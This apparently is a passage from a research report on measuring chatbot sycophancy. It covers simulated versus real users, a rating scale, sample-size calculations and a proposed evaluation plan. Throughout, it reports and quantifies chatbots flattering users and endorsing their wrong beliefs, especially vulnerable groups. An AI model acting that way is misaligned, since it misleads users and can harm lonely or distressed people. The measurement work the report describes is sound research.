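In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the same people. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models. For individuals, however, agreement between the real and simulated rankings was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 between two measures of the same person's preferences.

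The simulated users were also more sycophantic than real people (3.4 compared with 1.2 out of 10) and more often repeated details from their profiles. A simulated lonely person might therefore mention loneliness far more than a real one would, which could exaggerate how differently a chatbot treats lonely people. The models also became about 0.4 points more sycophantic with simulated users. When a real person became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic as well, but when a simulated user did, the next reply was slightly less sycophantic.

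Other comparisons find that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users poorly predicted how well AI agents performed with real people, even in the United States, where the researchers expected the best match.

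The choice of simulator matters, though. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how often people objected in real conversations with chatbots. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the chatbot challenged their view and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mainly to whether the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected a belief it was supposed to hold. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to matching people's sensitivity to being challenged, but pushed back too often overall. Researchers should check each simulator against real conversations before using it.

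It is even harder to simulate how an AI influences people. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. For differences in reliance between topics such as mathematics and law, estimates from the most accurate simulated users were off by 8.3 percentage points on average, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. The models were fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

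*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) raises the more basic concern that an experiment on simulated users can mislead in the same way as a study without random assignment. Changing the chatbot's reply may also change what kind of person the model simulates. A researcher could then mistake a difference between two simulated people for an effect of the reply.

A simulation's rules can also build in its conclusion. In the simulated classroom of *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, students with access to an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant than students without one. But the rules raised a student's self-reliance whenever the student dealt with a worry without the chatbot, so self-reliance could never fall in the classroom that had no chatbot. The researchers state that their figures do not measure effects on people.

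*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to state the level at which they have compared twins with people, because a twin can match people at one level but not at another. In sycophancy evaluations, simulated users are most useful for finding bad conversations for people to examine. They are not yet good enough to estimate how much more susceptible one group is than another.

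### Behaviour, perception and belief

A chatbot's behavior, how sycophantic people think it is, and how much it changes their beliefs are separate outcomes. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her sister is entirely to blame for a quarrel. A reviewer who has heard both sides might call the reply sycophantic, while the woman thinks it is fair and becomes more confident that she is right. Another user might find the same reply fawning and still become more confident.

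The experiments with faulty programs and warning labels, described earlier, support treating these outcomes separately. Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, also told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise the sycophancy.

Researchers can measure the chatbot's behaviour by checking whether its reply leaves out something the user needed to hear. In personal conflicts, for example, they can check whether the reply considers the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI was less likely than the non-sycophantic one to mention the other person or that person's perspective. Measuring changes in users' beliefs, however, requires real participants and random assignment.

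### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Researchers can measure perceived sycophancy with the eight-item Social Sycophancy Scale, which Rehani and colleagues introduced in March 2026. Raters read a conversation and score each item from 1 to 5. The table shows how much ratings of sycophantic and challenging chatbots differed on each of the scale's three facets, and how each facet related to trust in the chatbot.

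| Facet | What raters judge | Difference between chatbots (*d*) | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Whether it supports the user without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | Whether it flatters, seems eager to please and tries to win favour | 1.85 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | Whether it seems enthusiastic about the user and the conversation | 0.46 | 0.24 |
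| Whole scale | All eight statements | 2.32 | −0.08 |

These results come from 291 people, who each read one of 16 conversations. On average, they rated the sycophantic chatbots 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2.32 means that about 99% of the ratings for sycophantic chatbots were above the average for challenging ones. In a second sample of 295 people, who read different conversations, the difference was smaller but still very large (*d* = 1.57).

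The scale can therefore distinguish a flattering chatbot from a critical one. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had instructed the chatbots to behave in opposite ways. Two commercial chatbots would probably differ much less, and it is not yet clear how well the scale could distinguish them.

Reporting only the total score could hide important changes. People trusted obsequious chatbots less but excited ones more. If a developer made a chatbot less obsequious and more excited, its total score might stay the same while people trusted it more.

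Language models can apply the scale too. When GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 838 conversations, their ratings separated the sycophantic chatbots from the others even more sharply than people's ratings had (*d* = 4.47 to 5.09). But people rated the sycophantic chatbots as only slightly more excited than the others (3.93 compared with 3.51), whereas GPT-4 rated them as much more excited (4.92 compared with 2.76). Perhaps GPT-4's ratings on every statement reflected how sycophantic the chatbot seemed overall. Researchers should check automated ratings of each facet against human ratings before relying on them.

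Everyone in these studies also judged somebody else's conversation. People may be worse at noticing flattery when they are the ones receiving it. If lonely users rated their own chatbots as less sycophantic than other users rated theirs, the lonely users might have received less sycophancy or just noticed less of it. Asking both groups to also rate the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

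### How many cases?

To estimate how often a chatbot is sycophantic to a group, the number of cases needed is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The number is largest when p is 0.5, so that is a cautious choice if the rate is unknown. For a margin of 5 percentage points:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

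If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of users would need about 19,200 cases (384 ÷ 0.02) to include 384 from the group, whereas sampling the group directly would need only 384.

The cases must be independent. Eight replies to each of 48 prompts also make 384 cases, but replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. If m is the number of replies per prompt and r is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, then:

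effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 384 replies would give only as much precision as about 124 independent ones, and the margin of error would be almost 9 points instead of 5.

Finding out whether a trait changes people's susceptibility is much more expensive. For an experiment that splits people evenly between two chatbots, the total number of participants needed is approximately:

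N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SD is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The confidence interval from Cheng and colleagues' live chat implies an SD of about 1.63 for how right people felt. The same formula works for the average effect of sycophancy and for b3, the change in that effect per standard deviation of a trait.

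| What the experiment should detect | Difference (points) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect in the live chat | 1.03 | about 80 |
| A large moderator | 0.3 per SD | about 930 |
| A small moderator | 0.1 per SD | about 8,300 |

These figures hold only if the questionnaire measures the trait perfectly. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, detecting the small moderator would take about 11,900 participants. A developer can easily generate 19,200 replies from a chatbot, but recruiting 8,300 people for every new model would be impractical.

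### How to report the results

A report should give each group's result with a confidence interval, identify the worst group and calculate an average weighted by the groups' shares of real use:

weighted average = sum over groups of (share × rate)

The table gives an invented example with 384 cases from each group.

| Group | Share of conversations | Rate of sycophancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
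| In acute distress | 2% | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| Lonely, but not in acute distress | 8% | 25% | 21% to 29% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 10% | 7% to 13% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 12% | 9% to 15% |

The weighted average describes the typical conversation, and the first row shows where the problem is worst. An unweighted average of the three rates would be 32%, which describes neither the typical conversation nor the worst case. If the groups overlap, the calculation will count some people twice. If the shares are uncertain, the report should show how much the average changes under other plausible shares.

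The group with the worst result in an evaluation may have scored worst only by chance. Suppose ten groups all have a true rate of 20% and researchers test 100 cases from each. The highest of the ten results will be about 26% on average. Retesting the worst-scoring group on new cases would show whether it really is worse.

### An example of a complete evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is less sycophantic about personal conflicts and health than the old one. It could start with 400 situations in which the user is wrong and 200 in which the user is right. The second set would show whether the chatbot has become too critical. Each situation would have six versions: one with no personal details, one with an irrelevant detail, and four in which the user is lonely, acutely distressed, strongly resistant to disagreement, or under 18.

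| Part | Size | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 600 situations × 6 versions × 2 chatbots = 7,200 replies | How often each chatbot is sycophantic or too critical, by group |
| Simulated conversations | 50 situations × 6 versions × 2 simulators × 2 chatbots = 1,200 conversations | Examples of sycophancy that grows over many turns |
| Human experiment | About 4,200 adults | Whether loneliness changes how much sycophancy affects beliefs |

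For the fixed prompts, human reviewers would agree on what each reply needed to include. A language model could then classify the replies, with people checking a sample from every group. Because both chatbots would answer the same prompts, the company could compare them fairly precisely. If their results differed on a fifth of the 400 situations, the margin of error for the change in a group's rate would be about 4 percentage points.

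Before collecting data, the company should write down what would stop the release, such as a rise of more than 5 points in any group. It should also check that its two simulators push back at roughly the same moments as real users. People would then read the worst simulated conversations, but the simulated users would not count towards the groups' rates.

The human experiment would follow the design proposed earlier for testing anthropomorphism, but with only two chatbots, one sycophantic and one neutral. Participants would complete questionnaires on all three psychological traits and on attitudes towards AI several days before the conversation, and the Social Sycophancy Scale after it. Adjusting for their first rating of how right they felt would again roughly halve the number of people needed, from about 8,300 to about 4,200.

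Loneliness would be the only trait with a main test, and analyses of the other traits would be exploratory. The experiment would leave out children and people in crisis for ethical reasons, so the company would have to protect them without knowing how susceptible they are. The company would not need to repeat the experiment for every release, because it is mainly about people rather than one version of the chatbot.

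### Objections

Reducing sycophancy for everyone is a good aim whichever traits turn out to matter, but only results by group can show whether a reduction has reached everyone. A chatbot can become less sycophantic on average while flattering a small group more. Experiments have found few reliable moderators of susceptibility, and Cheng and colleagues wrote in their preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible, but that is no reason to ignore differences in how much flattery each group receives.

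Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If researchers run 20 independent tests and no group really differs, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the usual 5% level. The best protection is to choose a few groups in advance. Researchers can also use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results they call significant. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest one that is no bigger than 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. When Chen and colleagues applied this correction to their findings on stereotyping, it barely changed how many were significant, because the effects were so large.

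The most serious objections are that sorting users by trait invades their privacy, encourages stereotypes and is paternalistic. In the PRISM-X survey, Kirk and colleagues found that people considered chatbots more acceptable when they adapted to preferences users had given directly (74 out of 100) than when they inferred things about users (53). Using psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable methods.

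These objections apply mainly to treating groups differently in everyday use, and less to testing across groups. A company can use invented prompts and paid volunteers to test how its chatbot responds to loneliness, without finding out which of its customers are lonely. Testing can also reveal unequal treatment that nobody intended. It still carries some risk of stereotyping, so researchers should say how much the groups overlap and not assume that everyone in a group responds alike.

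Treating people differently requires the chatbot to guess who belongs to which group, and it will often be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are highly vulnerable, and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. It will flag 18 vulnerable users and 98 others, so only about one in six flagged users will be vulnerable. If the chatbot became sterner with everyone flagged, it would patronise the 98 who were flagged by mistake. It might also withhold affirmation from vulnerable people who find it helpful.

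A chatbot can avoid much of this by responding to what someone says instead of guessing what they are like. If a user says they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the chatbot should explain the danger whether or not the user seems lonely.
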